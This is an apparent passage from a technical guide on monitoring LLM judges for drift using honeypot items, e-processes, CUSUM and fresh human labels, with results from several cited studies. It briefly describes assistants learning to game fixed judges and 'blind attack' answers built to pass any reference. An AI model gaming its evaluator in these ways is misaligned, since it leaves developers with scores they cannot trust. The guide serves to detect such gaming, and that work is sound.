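Crowdsourcing projects use a related check, the gold question. The organiser mixes questions with known answers into the paid work and drops workers who miss too many. Gold questions mainly catch careless individuals. Honeypot items can catch careless scoring by an LLM judge and also a shift in its standard, as re-scored exams do for a whole group of graders.

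### Types of honeypot item

| Item | Example | Correct result | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with human scores | Saved answers that people rated from 0 to 4 | Scores close to the human ones | A harsher or more lenient standard |
| Exact duplicates | The same travel post in both slots | Tie | Position bias or invented preferences |
| Empty or content-free answers | A blank, or a promise of a solution with nothing after it | Fail | A judge or parser that passes answers without checking them |
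| Pairs with a constructed difference | A full answer and a copy that lacks one required fact | The full answer wins | Failure to notice real differences |
| Correct answers with a false reference | "Salt Lake City" when the reference says "Penguin" | Fail | A judge that ignores the reference |

Several of these items resemble the test types in CheckList, an older method for testing language software that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* mentions. A blank answer that must fail tests minimum functionality, duplicates test invariance, and a constructed difference tests whether the verdict changes in the expected direction.

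Answers with human scores need a label for each criterion the judge reports. *Who Drifted* took its main anchors from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated assistants' answers on five criteria. When a stricter prompt replaced the original, the same judge's helpfulness scores fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its verbosity scores rose by 0.025. The average over all five criteria fell by only about 0.08, about half the drop in helpfulness.

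### Preferences between identical answers

A judge that compares two copies of the same text has no reason to prefer either. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls such a preference "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The researchers first gave three judges 40 comparisons each of empty answers, answers containing only spaces, and ordinary text.

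All three judges called a tie on all 40 ordinary duplicates, but Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank answers. The paper's first version, from June 2026, combined the counts and reported a preference rate of 66.7%, which makes Llama look as if it picks winners between ordinary duplicates. The revised version counts them separately. A developer whose software rejects blank answers before they reach the judge can ignore the blank count, and anyone else should treat it as a fault in handling blanks. The 80 comparisons also cover only two cases, because each kind of blank was tested with a single prompt repeated 40 times.

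The larger test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of answers labelled better or worse. For each question, Usami and colleagues paired the better answer with a copy of itself and with a worse answer of similar length. The judges worked under a neutral prompt and under a strict prompt that told them to pick a winner only if it had a material advantage.

| Judge | Prompt | Duplicates with a winner, of 102 | Better answer chosen |
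|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 86.8% |

A count of zero doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a judge never picks a winner in *n* independent pairs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate at which it picks one is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 2.9% for 102 pairs. For gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt, the limit is 6.0%, so the test could not show that its rate was below the 5% that Usami and colleagues allowed.

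Testing with duplicates shows little about how a judge treats different answers of equal quality. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same list of requirements in different words. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B judged each pair in both orders. Llama picked a winner every time and Qwen 99% of the time, although both had called every ordinary duplicate a tie. Llama picked the same position in both orders for 58 of the pairs. Qwen did this for 32 pairs and picked the same text in both orders for another 27.

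Some of those preferences may have been reasonable, since two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in quality. Such pairs should become honeypot items only after people have confirmed that they deserve a tie. For code, a program can confirm this. Usami and colleagues built 96 pairs of differently written functions and checked that both functions in each pair gave the same output for every input in a fixed range. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super judged every pair a tie, whichever function came first, though the functions were simple.

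### Why an obvious item can miss a shift

Qwen2.5 32B called every duplicate a tie both with and without the strict prompt, so a monitor that used only duplicates would have shown no change. Yet the strict prompt lowered the judge's share of correct choices by 23.5 points. The judge had become less likely to pick a winner, with ties rising from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons and wrong choices falling from 35 to 16.

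The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a judge estimates an answer's quality with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point, and its passing threshold rises from 5 to 6.

| True quality | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 5.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 7 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The best and worst answers get almost the same verdicts as before, but the pass rate for the borderline answer falls by 38 points. A honeypot set with only excellent and terrible answers would look stable even as the judge began to fail many ordinary ones.

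Honeypot pairs in which one answer is deliberately made better should include some with small differences. Usami and colleagues wrote answers to ten tasks that each had five required elements, varying how many each answer contained. When the better answer had five more elements, all three judges in the first experiment always chose it. When it had only one more, Llama 3.1 8B chose it 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 32B 94% and Qwen2.5 14B 100%. A strict prompt lowered Qwen2.5 32B's rate to 50%.

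Borderline items take more work to label because people disagree about them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts agreed on only 89.3% of 84 web-agent records, even though these were an ordinary mix. Several people should grade each borderline answer, and the developer should store their average grade. The judge's verdict on any one of these items may also flip by chance, so the developer should look at the judge's average over many of them.

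Obvious items are still useful because a failure on one points to a serious fault. When Usami and colleagues tested Devstral Small 2 as a judge, it wrapped 211 of 612 verdicts in code-formatting marks that the parser rejected. This happened on 188 of 306 requests with the neutral prompt but only 23 of 306 with the strict one, so an edit to the criteria can also change how many verdicts the parser rejects. Blank answers are just as useful, since Lyu and colleagues found that a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept an empty one.

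### Checking answers against a false reference

A judge that grades against a reference answer should change its verdict when the reference changes. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect "blind attacks", its term for answers that pass whatever the reference is. The judge grades each submission twice, first against the true reference and then against an unrelated false one. A correct answer should pass the first check and fail the second. If an answer passes both, the method flags it as an attack.

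Liu and colleagues tested this on 600 questions. For each question, they gave the judges a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that only reworded the question. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, one check | Correct answers accepted, both checks | Attacks accepted, one check | Attacks accepted, both checks |
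|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 94.7% | 95.8% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.5% | 92.5% | 80.2% | 2–3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.2% | 87.3% | 61.8% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.0% | 75.7% | 77.7% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 20.2% | 87.2% | 12% |

The second check stopped nearly all attacks on the stronger judges and rejected few correct answers, but it helped little with the weakest judge, Llama. Llama accepted 89% of the correct answers, but only 20% remained after the second check, so in most cases it either also accepted the answer against a false reference or returned no usable verdict.

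The prompts account for part of these results. The first told the judge to pass an input that "aligns with the question". A reworded question does, so a judge that followed its instructions closely would accept the attack. The second prompt explicitly told the judge to pass rephrased questions. That makes this attack easy to flag, and the results may not carry over to attacks the prompt does not describe.

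A honeypot item can pair a fixed question and its correct answer with a fixed false reference. The judge should always fail the answer because it doesn't match the reference. Using false references to grade new answers can also catch some kinds of gaming that fixed items miss, but only on tasks with reference answers. In both cases, the false reference must be clearly unrelated to the true one. Liu and colleagues suggest using several false references in case one overlaps with the true one by accident.

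### Coverage, resemblance and secrecy

The items should cover the whole range of scores, because a judge can drift in opposite directions at the two ends. Between versions 3 and 4, Gemma became harsher on weak research proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so items from only one end would have shown only one of these changes.

Honeypot items should also cover the topics and tasks in the evaluation, with enough items on each to examine it separately. *Who Drifted* pools its anchors across topics, which makes the monitor less sensitive to drift in a single topic. With six equally common topics, a drop of 0.30 on one topic lowers the overall average by only 0.05. Usami and colleagues found a similar problem with accuracy when they tested a Qwen3.5 judge on 485 further questions. With the strict prompt, it chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons overall but in only 38% of those about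 following precise instructions.

Honeypot items should have the same prompt, format and typical length as ordinary items, even though an LLM judge doesn't remember earlier requests as a crowd worker might. Otherwise, they will test a standard that the judge doesn't apply to real answers. On 32 of the coding tasks, Usami and colleagues added a third answer to the prompt and told the judge to ignore it when choosing. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.8's rate of correct ties on equivalent functions fell from 100% to 86%. The developer should mix honeypot items into the normal stream of requests and turn caching off, since a stored verdict would hide any drift.

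Secrecy matters because the next judge may have trained on any public item. It could then score the published answers correctly even if its standard for other answers had changed. Usami and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such exposure with RewardBench 2. Private items are safer, but every check sends them to the judge's provider, so it makes sense to hold some in reserve. If the reserve items show drift and the regular ones don't, the regular ones have probably leaked.

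A developer can also spoil the items by using them to improve the judge. The judge's results would then look better on those items than on other answers, as with Wahi's judge of code repositories, and each round of tuning would correct its scores on those items alone. *Who Drifted* keeps its anchors out of all calibration of the main monitor. Examples for writing the rubric or prompt should come from a separate set.

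### What frozen answers cannot reveal

An unchanged judge gives the frozen answers the same scores however much the assistant changes. If an assistant learns to game the judge, it does so with new answers that are not in the honeypot set. In Wang's training experiments, the weakest judges came to accept every answer even though the judges' weights stayed fixed. Honeypot items would have correctly shown no drift throughout.

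A fixed judge can also become more lenient toward new answers even when nobody has trained an assistant to please it. Li had three judges assess the attempts of 35 coding agents at 250 software problems and used software tests as the standard for correctness. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed attempts from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than from the weaker half. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, well within chance, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. A honeypot set of older attempts would have missed this because its scores would not have changed.

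It is tempting to use the honeypot results to correct the scores of new answers. If the judge accepts a share *T* of the correct honeypot answers and a share *F* of the wrong ones, a pass rate of *p* implies an accuracy of

$$\hat a = \frac{p - F}{T - F}$$

This works only if *T* and *F* are the same for the new answers as for the honeypot items. Suppose they are 0.90 and 0.60 on the honeypot items, and the old and new assistants are each right half the time. The judge passes 75% of the old assistant's answers, which the formula adjusts to 50%. The new assistant's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 70% of them and the pass rate rises to 80%. The formula adjusts that to 67%, turning a false gain of 5 points into one of 17.

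Li tested this kind of correction with labelled answers from each agent's previous version. The average error in the comparison between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase is noise, because dividing by a small *T* − *F* magnifies any error in the estimated rates. A developer who wants to know how the judge treats current answers needs correct labels for a sample of them, from people or from a hidden answer key.

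### Refreshing the items and their labels

Some of those newly labelled answers can join the honeypot set, which keeps it closer to the answers the judge now scores. But a new item has no earlier scores, so the developer has to score it with the current judge before changing anything else. Suppose the judge overrates the old items by 0.3 points and the new ones by 0.8 on the same day. The difference comes from the items. If the next version of the judge overrates the new items by 0.9, it has drifted by 0.1 points. Comparing that 0.9 with the old items' 0.3 would wrongly give a drift of 0.6.

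Over several refreshes, the total drift is the sum of the drifts measured on each set, and its error grows with each measurement. Four measurements with independent standard errors of 0.05 give a total with a standard error of 0.10. Keeping some of the original items in every set also allows the total drift to be measured directly. Items should leave the set if they have leaked or if the right answer has changed, as it might for a question about who holds a public office.

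The people who label the items can drift too. NAEP's agreement statistics for writing differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, which NCES attributes mainly to changes in scoring policies and procedures. In 2002, graders often discussed difficult responses in pairs or groups, while in 2007 they scored every response alone. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Inc.'s account of its own research, reports that graders became slightly harsher on short English answers, with mixed results on essays. The estimated cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

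A developer can check for this as NAEP does, by mixing some old answers into each new batch without telling the labellers. If the new labellers score those answers lower than the original labellers did, the new labels are stricter, and an unchanged judge will seem too lenient on the new items.

Sometimes a company changes its standard on purpose, for example by deciding that flattery should count against an answer. The frozen labels then reflect the old standard, and a judge that follows the new rubric will appear to have drifted. *Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the items against the current standard to establish a new baseline. Earlier and later scores then belong to separate series. NCES made a similar break when the writing assessment moved to computers in 2011, and it reports no cross-year agreement for that year.

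## Detecting drift from honeypot scores and telling it from a change in the assistant

Suppose an assistant's average helpfulness score falls from 0.75 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the assistant has become worse or the judge has become harsher, and the daily scores look the same in both cases. A developer who guesses wrong may withdraw a good update or leave a bad one in place. Honeypot scores help because only a change on the judging side can shift them for long, but they vary by chance, so the developer needs a rule for how large a shift should raise an alarm.

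### False alarms from repeated tests

A developer can use a significance test to compare recent honeypot scores with a baseline, raising an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. This works when the test is run once, but a dashboard that updates all day repeats it many times. Ten independent tests produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and 50 tests do so 92% of the time. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as monitoring continues.

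*Who Drifted* reran a 5% test after each new honeypot score, using a rolling window of recent scores, in simulated streams where neither the judge nor the assistant changed. With about 240 honeypot scores per stream, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistants' answers and 67% of the streams of summaries.

A team that evaluates its assistant four times a year can limit false alarms from repeated testing by dividing the 5% significance level by four. Continuous monitoring can't use this correction because it has no fixed number of tests. Before each evaluation, the team can rescore the whole anchor set and compare each item's new score with its old one. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 200 items, the average change has a standard error of 0.014, so an average shift of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

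### Building an e-process

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that a developer can check after every observation without raising the false-alarm rate. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the money does not grow on average, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

In *Who Drifted*, the monitor regularly draws one honeypot item at random and has the current judge score it. If *y* is the judge's score and *h* the human label, both from 0 to 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1. The monitor rescales this gap to run from 0 to 1:

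$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

The baseline *g*₀ is the average of *g* over the whole anchor set when monitoring starts, so a judge that has always been more generous than people does not trigger an alarm. Each new score then multiplies the evidence by a factor *e*:

$$e_{\text{harsher}} = 1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g), \qquad e_{\text{more lenient}} = 1 + \lambda\,(g - g_0)$$

The bet, λ, may depend only on earlier scores. Its upper limit, about 2 when the judge and the labels agree on average, keeps the evidence from becoming negative. The paper's text appears to swap the names of the two directions, but its formula works as shown here.

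With a baseline of 0.5 and a bet of 1, an item that people scored 0.75 and the judge scored 0.50 has a *g* of 0.375, which multiplies the evidence for a harsher judge by 1.125. If the judge scores the next item 1.00 where people scored it 0.75, the factor is 0.875. The product of the two factors is 0.98, so the errors roughly cancel out. A harsher judge produces more factors above 1 than below, and the product grows.

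The false-alarm guarantee holds because the bets are fair. If the judge has not changed, *g* averages *g*₀, so each factor averages 1, and so does the product. The product may still reach 100 at some point, with probability *p*. A gambler who stops at that point would end with at least 100*p* on average, but no stopping rule can raise the average above 1. So *p* is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

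The monitor tracks a separate product for each rubric and direction. With *R* rubrics and a total false-alarm rate of α, the alarm threshold is

$$\frac{2R}{\alpha} = \frac{2 \times 5}{0.1} = 100$$

for five rubrics and a 10% rate. Each of the ten products has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by accident, which adds up to at most 10%.

### How many honeypot scores an alarm takes

In *Who Drifted*, the stricter prompt's drop of 0.152 in helpfulness scores becomes 0.076 after rescaling. With a bet of 1 and no noise, each honeypot score multiplies the evidence by 1.076, and the number of scores needed is

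$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.076} \approx 63$$

If the judge scores one honeypot item for every five of the assistant's answers, the alarm comes after 315 answers. The measured median was 370.

The close match is partly luck. At the maximum bet of about 2, a noise-free monitor would need only 33 honeypot scores, or 165 answers. The real monitor has to set its bet from noisy scores, which slows detection. A stricter false-alarm rate also slows detection, but lowering it from 10% to 1% raises the threshold to 1,000 and the number of scores in the example only from 63 to 95.

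### Attributing a drop to the judge or the assistant

The developer also needs a monitor for the assistant. In *Who Drifted*, a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every answer, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them. This *main monitor* runs a separate e-process for each combination of rubric and topic, and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average score for a combination has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. It treats the strong judge's scores as correct, so it can raise an alarm if that judge becomes harsher, even if the assistant hasn't got worse.

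The strong judge also scores the honeypot items, and the e-processes described above form an *anchor monitor*. The order of the two monitors' alarms determines the verdict. After a main alarm, the developer waits for *W* further answers, called the *guard window*, before concluding that the assistant has changed.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor | No change found |
| Anchor monitor alone, before the main monitor, or up to *W* answers after it | Judge |
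| Main monitor alone, or more than *W* answers before the anchor monitor | Assistant |

After a judge change, the verdict is correct only if the anchor monitor raises its alarm before the main monitor does, or within the guard window that follows the main monitor's alarm. In one simulated stream, the stricter judge prompt took effect after 300 answers. The anchor monitor raised its alarm at answer 735 and the main monitor at answer 1,098, so the developer correctly blamed the judge. If the main monitor had raised its alarm at answer 500 with a guard window of 50, the developer would have blamed the assistant at answer 550, long before there was enough honeypot evidence to trigger the anchor monitor.

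Widening the window only delays the verdict. With a window of 300, the developer sees 60 more honeypot scores before blaming the assistant. The chance of a wrong judge verdict stays within the anchor monitor's 10% limit, because that limit already covers the whole monitoring period.

If the judge and the assistant both change, the verdict is "judge" whenever the anchor monitor reacts in time. This is deliberate, because the main monitor cannot be trusted when the judge it relies on has changed. A "judge" verdict therefore does not rule out a change in the assistant.

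### Results for two judge changes

*Who Drifted* tests the method on two datasets of 1,498 items each: assistants' answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries of Reddit posts. Unless noted otherwise, each experiment below used 60 simulated streams per condition. Each stream had 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. The paper calls this a version bump, although it is a switch to a smaller model. The new judge was slightly more lenient. On both datasets, the largest average shift on any rubric was about 0.07.

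| Honeypot items in the set | Honeypot scores per answer | Honeypot scores after the change | Detected, assistants' answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 180 | 100% | 83% |

A set of 50 items had almost no chance of detecting the drift with this schedule. A shift of 0.072 becomes 0.036 after rescaling. Even with a bet of 2 and no noise, the evidence would take 67 scores to reach 100, and only 45 were available.

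In the table, the size of the set and the frequency of scoring change together, but frequency probably matters more for the speed of detection. The monitor draws one item at a time, so a larger set makes the items more representative of the assistant's work but doesn't produce evidence any faster. A separate test used the stricter prompt, 30 streams per condition and a fixed set of 200 items. On HelpSteer2, scoring one item per five answers instead of one per 20 cut the median delay from 830 to 430 answers.

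None of these runs produced an "assistant" verdict, but the design partly guaranteed that, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores that the main monitor uses. The table shows how many of 120 streams led to a wrong "assistant" verdict with 200 honeypot items and one item scored for every five answers.

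| Guard window | Assistants' answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 | 5 |
| 150 answers | 18 | 1 |
| 300 answers | 10 | 0 |

The summaries did better because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, by up to 0.23, so the anchor monitor reacted sooner. The paper's abstract gives the perfect result as 240 out of 240, but the results table has only 120 such streams. In half of those streams the assistant had also become worse, and a "judge" verdict still counts as correct even though it leaves the assistant's decline unreported.

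With too few honeypot scores, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. In a test that artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and left the assistant unchanged, the method used 50 honeypot items and scored one per 20 answers. It wrongly attributed the drop to the assistant in 48 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on the summaries. With 200 items and one scored per five answers, it made this mistake in none of the HelpSteer2 streams and five of the summary streams. A developer who adds only a few honeypot items to a sensitive main monitor may therefore get confident verdicts that are usually wrong after a judge change.

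The main monitor also missed many real declines. It identified a worse assistant in 41 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on the summaries. In a wider test on HelpSteer2, with 20 streams per condition, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the rubric and topic. It was close to zero for complexity and verbosity, where the cheap judge's scores are unreliable. A "no change found" result is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has not got worse.

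The full set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer. The honeypot items accounted for 20 percentage points of that.

These results come from a single-author preprint that built its streams from stored scores. The sixty streams show how much the outcome depends on which answers happen to arrive, but they all repeat the same two real judge changes, so they give little evidence of how often the method would catch another one.

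### Longer monitoring and noisier judges

The simulations use stored scores, so they also omit two problems that a developer would face in live use. The first is error in the baseline. In the simulations, an unchanged judge always repeats its earlier score for a honeypot item, but a live judge's scores vary. If repeated scores of an item have a standard deviation of 0.1, a baseline from one pass over 200 items will typically be off by about 0.007. An unchanged judge will then seem to have permanently shifted by that amount, and an e-process that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. The developer can score each item several times to get a better baseline, or ignore shifts below a set size, as the main monitor does.

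The other problem is that a long quiet period can make the monitor slow. *Who Drifted* sets the bet from past deviations, *d*, using roughly

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{mean}(d)}{\text{mean}(d^2)}$$

where *d* is *g*₀ − *g* when the monitor looks for a harsher judge. Suppose the rescaled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the judge's scores drop by 0.076 on this scale. After 60 quiet scores, as in the experiments, and 60 scores since the drop, the bet is about 1.5. After 6,000 quiet scores and the same 60 since the drop, it is only 0.03, so each honeypot score adds almost nothing to the evidence.

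Basing the bet on the last hundred or so scores would solve this without weakening the guarantee, since the bet would still depend only on past scores. The best window length would need testing, because a short window makes the bet noisier.

### CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and rank correlation

Factories have long used simpler methods to notice when a process shifts. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations from the baseline, subtracts a small allowance κ each time, and never lets the total fall below zero:

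$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - \kappa)$$

The alarm sounds when *C* passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.02, the total tends to fall back towards zero while the judge is unchanged, but rises by 0.056 per score on average after a shift of 0.076. Because the total cannot go below zero, a long period without a shift does not delay detection of a later one. But the developer has to choose the limit, usually by simulating streams of scores of a certain length with no shift, and the false-alarm rate rises if monitoring continues beyond that length.

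*Page–Hinkley* is closely related to CUSUM. *Who Drifted* sets the Page–Hinkley limit on 60 separate quiet streams so that about 10% of them give false alarms, then compares the method with the e-process. Each cell in the table gives the rate for assistants' answers, then the rate for summaries.

| Method | False alarms | New judge model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
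| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Repeated 5% test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |

These detection rates appear to exclude alarms raised before the change, which would explain why the e-process's rate for the new model is 97% here but 100% above.

The repeated test reacted fastest, but most of its detections are weak evidence of a change. On HelpSteer2, 45 of the 60 quiet streams, in which nothing changed, produced an alarm, 16 of them within the first 300 answers. Of the 44 quiet streams without an alarm by then, 29 produced one later. About two thirds of the test's 44 apparent detections would probably have happened without any change.

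The e-process clearly beat this version of Page–Hinkley, especially on the subtle change of model. But the comparison covers only one tuning of Page–Hinkley, which might have caught more changes with a smaller allowance. The quiet period was also only 60 honeypot scores long, which favours the e-process if long quiet periods weaken its bets.

All of these methods track average scores, so they can miss a judge that reorders answers without changing the average. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, suggest calculating Kendall's tau between a judge's old and current rankings of a fixed anchor set. They also suggest running a CUSUM or similar chart on the differences between human labels and the labels predicted from the judge's scores.

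Tau and the average score detect different changes. If a judge lowers every score by the same amount, the average falls but tau stays at 1. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the average hardly moved but tau was only 0.51. With the stricter prompt in *Who Drifted*, the average verbosity score also barely changed, but the new scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the old ones.

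A developer should compare tau with the value it usually takes between two runs of the unchanged judge. Landesberg and Narayan propose a permutation test, but if the test shuffles one of the rankings, a significant result shows only that the two rankings are related. They would almost certainly still be related if tau had dropped from 0.95 to 0.60, so a significant result doesn't rule out drift.

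### Fresh human labels

Some teams monitor a judge by having people label new answers instead of rescoring old ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this. An LLM writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and judges pass or reject them. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles, and the majority label counts as correct.

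The team then measures how well the judge and each person match the majority. It checks the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, the share of good ones that it passes, and how often its reasons for rejecting an explanation match the human reasons. On each measure, the judge must score at least

$$\text{mean of the raters} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation of the raters}$$

The limit falls when people disagree more, so a week of difficult explanations does not automatically count against the judge.

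With only three raters, the standard deviation is unreliable. If they catch 90%, 92% and 94% of bad explanations, the judge has to catch 88%, but if they catch 80%, 92% and 98%, it only has to catch 72%. One careless rater can therefore cause a serious decline in the judge to be missed. The raters also have an advantage over the judge, because each of them helps to determine the majority label.

The judge stayed within the limits throughout a five-week trial, so the procedure for retuning it never ran in live use. That could mean the judge was stable, or that the test was too weak to detect a change. Human reviewers found problems that the measures missed, such as explanations that compared stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts. The team revised its guidelines when such patterns recurred.

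Agreement on new answers can drop because the judge has changed or because the same judge is facing answers it handles badly, and the drop alone isn't enough to tell which. Kong and colleagues suggest that a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass points to the model writing the explanations as the cause. A harsher judge would cause the same fall, so this reading is safe only while other evidence shows that the judge is stable.

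Landesberg and Narayan give an example in which the judge stayed the same and only the answers differed. They used one assistant's answers to learn how GPT-4.1 nano's scores relate to labels from GPT-5, a more expensive model. They then tested whether the labels predicted from those scores were right on average for four other assistants. The predictions passed for three assistants but failed for the fourth, which had instructions to be unhelpful. Its predicted labels were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

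Fresh labels and honeypot items therefore work best together. If the judge's error on new answers grows while its honeypot scores stay the same, the answers have probably changed, possibly because of judge gaming. If both shift by a similar amount, judge drift is more likely. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 fresh labels for each assistant or period. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02.

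### What to do after an alarm

To confirm the alarm and look for a cause, the developer first checks the records for changes to the judge's version, prompt, parser or hosting company, then has the current judge score the whole anchor set. If the old version is still available, it should score the set again too. If its scores have also moved, the version change does not fully explain the alarm.

It also helps to estimate when the change happened, since the alarm comes later. In the test with the stricter prompt, half of the alarms on HelpSteer2 came more than 370 answers after the change, and all of those answers had been scored by the new standard. A plot of the running total of honeypot deviations is roughly flat before a change and slopes steadily afterwards, so the bend shows roughly where scoring by the old standard ended.

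To find out whether the assistant has changed as well, the developer can have the new judge score stored answers from before the drop (*x*) and after it (*y*), in random order. The difference J₂(*y*) − J₂(*x*) is unaffected by judge drift because the same judge gives both scores. The requests should be similar in both periods, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in difficulty. The developer can avoid this problem by running the old and new assistants on the same requests.

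The anchor monitor then needs a new baseline from the new judge. Each restart brings a new 10% chance of a false alarm, so a team that changes judges often should use a lower false-alarm rate for each period.

### Linking old and new scores

A developer who wants one continuous series of scores can use the anchor set to convert one judge's scores to the other's scale. Both judges score every item in the set, and the developer estimates the conversion from the paired scores. The simplest conversion adds a constant. A linear conversion also corrects for one judge using a wider or narrower range of the scale than the other, and an *isotonic* conversion can fit any curve that never goes down.

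*Who Drifted* tests these conversions between its cheap and strong judges, fitting them to 600 answers and checking them on another 600. On helpfulness, the cheap judge scored 0.13 too high but had a correlation of 0.81 with the strong judge, and the linear conversion reduced the typical error by 19%. On verbosity, the cheap judge scored 0.22 too high and had a correlation of only 0.23, yet the error fell by 49%. The conversion removed a large constant offset, but the cheap judge's scores were still a poor guide to which answers the strong judge would consider too long. A large drop in error therefore doesn't show that two judges are interchangeable.

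Fitting a line by ordinary regression can also understate the gaps between assistants. Suppose two judges use the scale identically, but chance errors on single answers reduce their correlation to 0.6. Regression then gives a slope of 0.6, which is right for predicting one judge's score on a single answer from the other's. An assistant's average over hundreds of answers has much less noise, so applying the same slope to averages would shrink a real one-point gap between assistants to 0.6. Matching the judges' means and standard deviations avoids this shrinkage in this example because the judges are equally noisy.

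Adding the same constant to every score cannot correct a judge-by-system interaction. For example, a new judge might score the anchor set 0.5 points lower than the old judge did. If it also penalizes long answers, it might score assistant X only 0.2 points lower but the more verbose assistant Y 0.8 points lower.

| Assistant | Old judge | New judge | New judge plus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
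| Y | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The correction brings the average of the two assistants back to 7.75. But it adds the same amount to both scores, so Y still trails X by 0.3 points instead of leading by 0.3. A linear conversion with a positive slope would also leave X ahead. An isotonic conversion of individual scores can sometimes change the order of the averages, but it still converts a 7 for a long answer to the same score as a 7 for a short one.

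A conversion can include the feature that the judge penalizes. Landesberg and Narayan ordered 90.9% of pairs of assistants correctly with raw judge scores, 91.8% with a conversion based only on the score, and 94.4% with one that also used answer length. They used GPT-5's scores as the standard, so any tendency of GPT-5 to score longer answers higher would count as correct. A developer also has to know which feature to include, and the next judge may penalize a different one.

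An evaluator can check for an interaction by having both judges score a sample of each assistant's stored answers. If the change in score per answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 answers per assistant give a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference between two assistants' shifts, so the difference of 0.6 in the example would be obvious. If the shifts are about equal, a constant correction is good enough. If they differ, or if the old judge is no longer available, the new judge should rescore the stored answers of every assistant in the ranking.

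Rescoring is often cheaper than working out a good conversion. *Who Drifted* gives a price of about $0.0016 per call to the strong judge, so rescoring 10,000 stored answers would cost about $16. Conversions are mainly useful for old results whose answers nobody kept.
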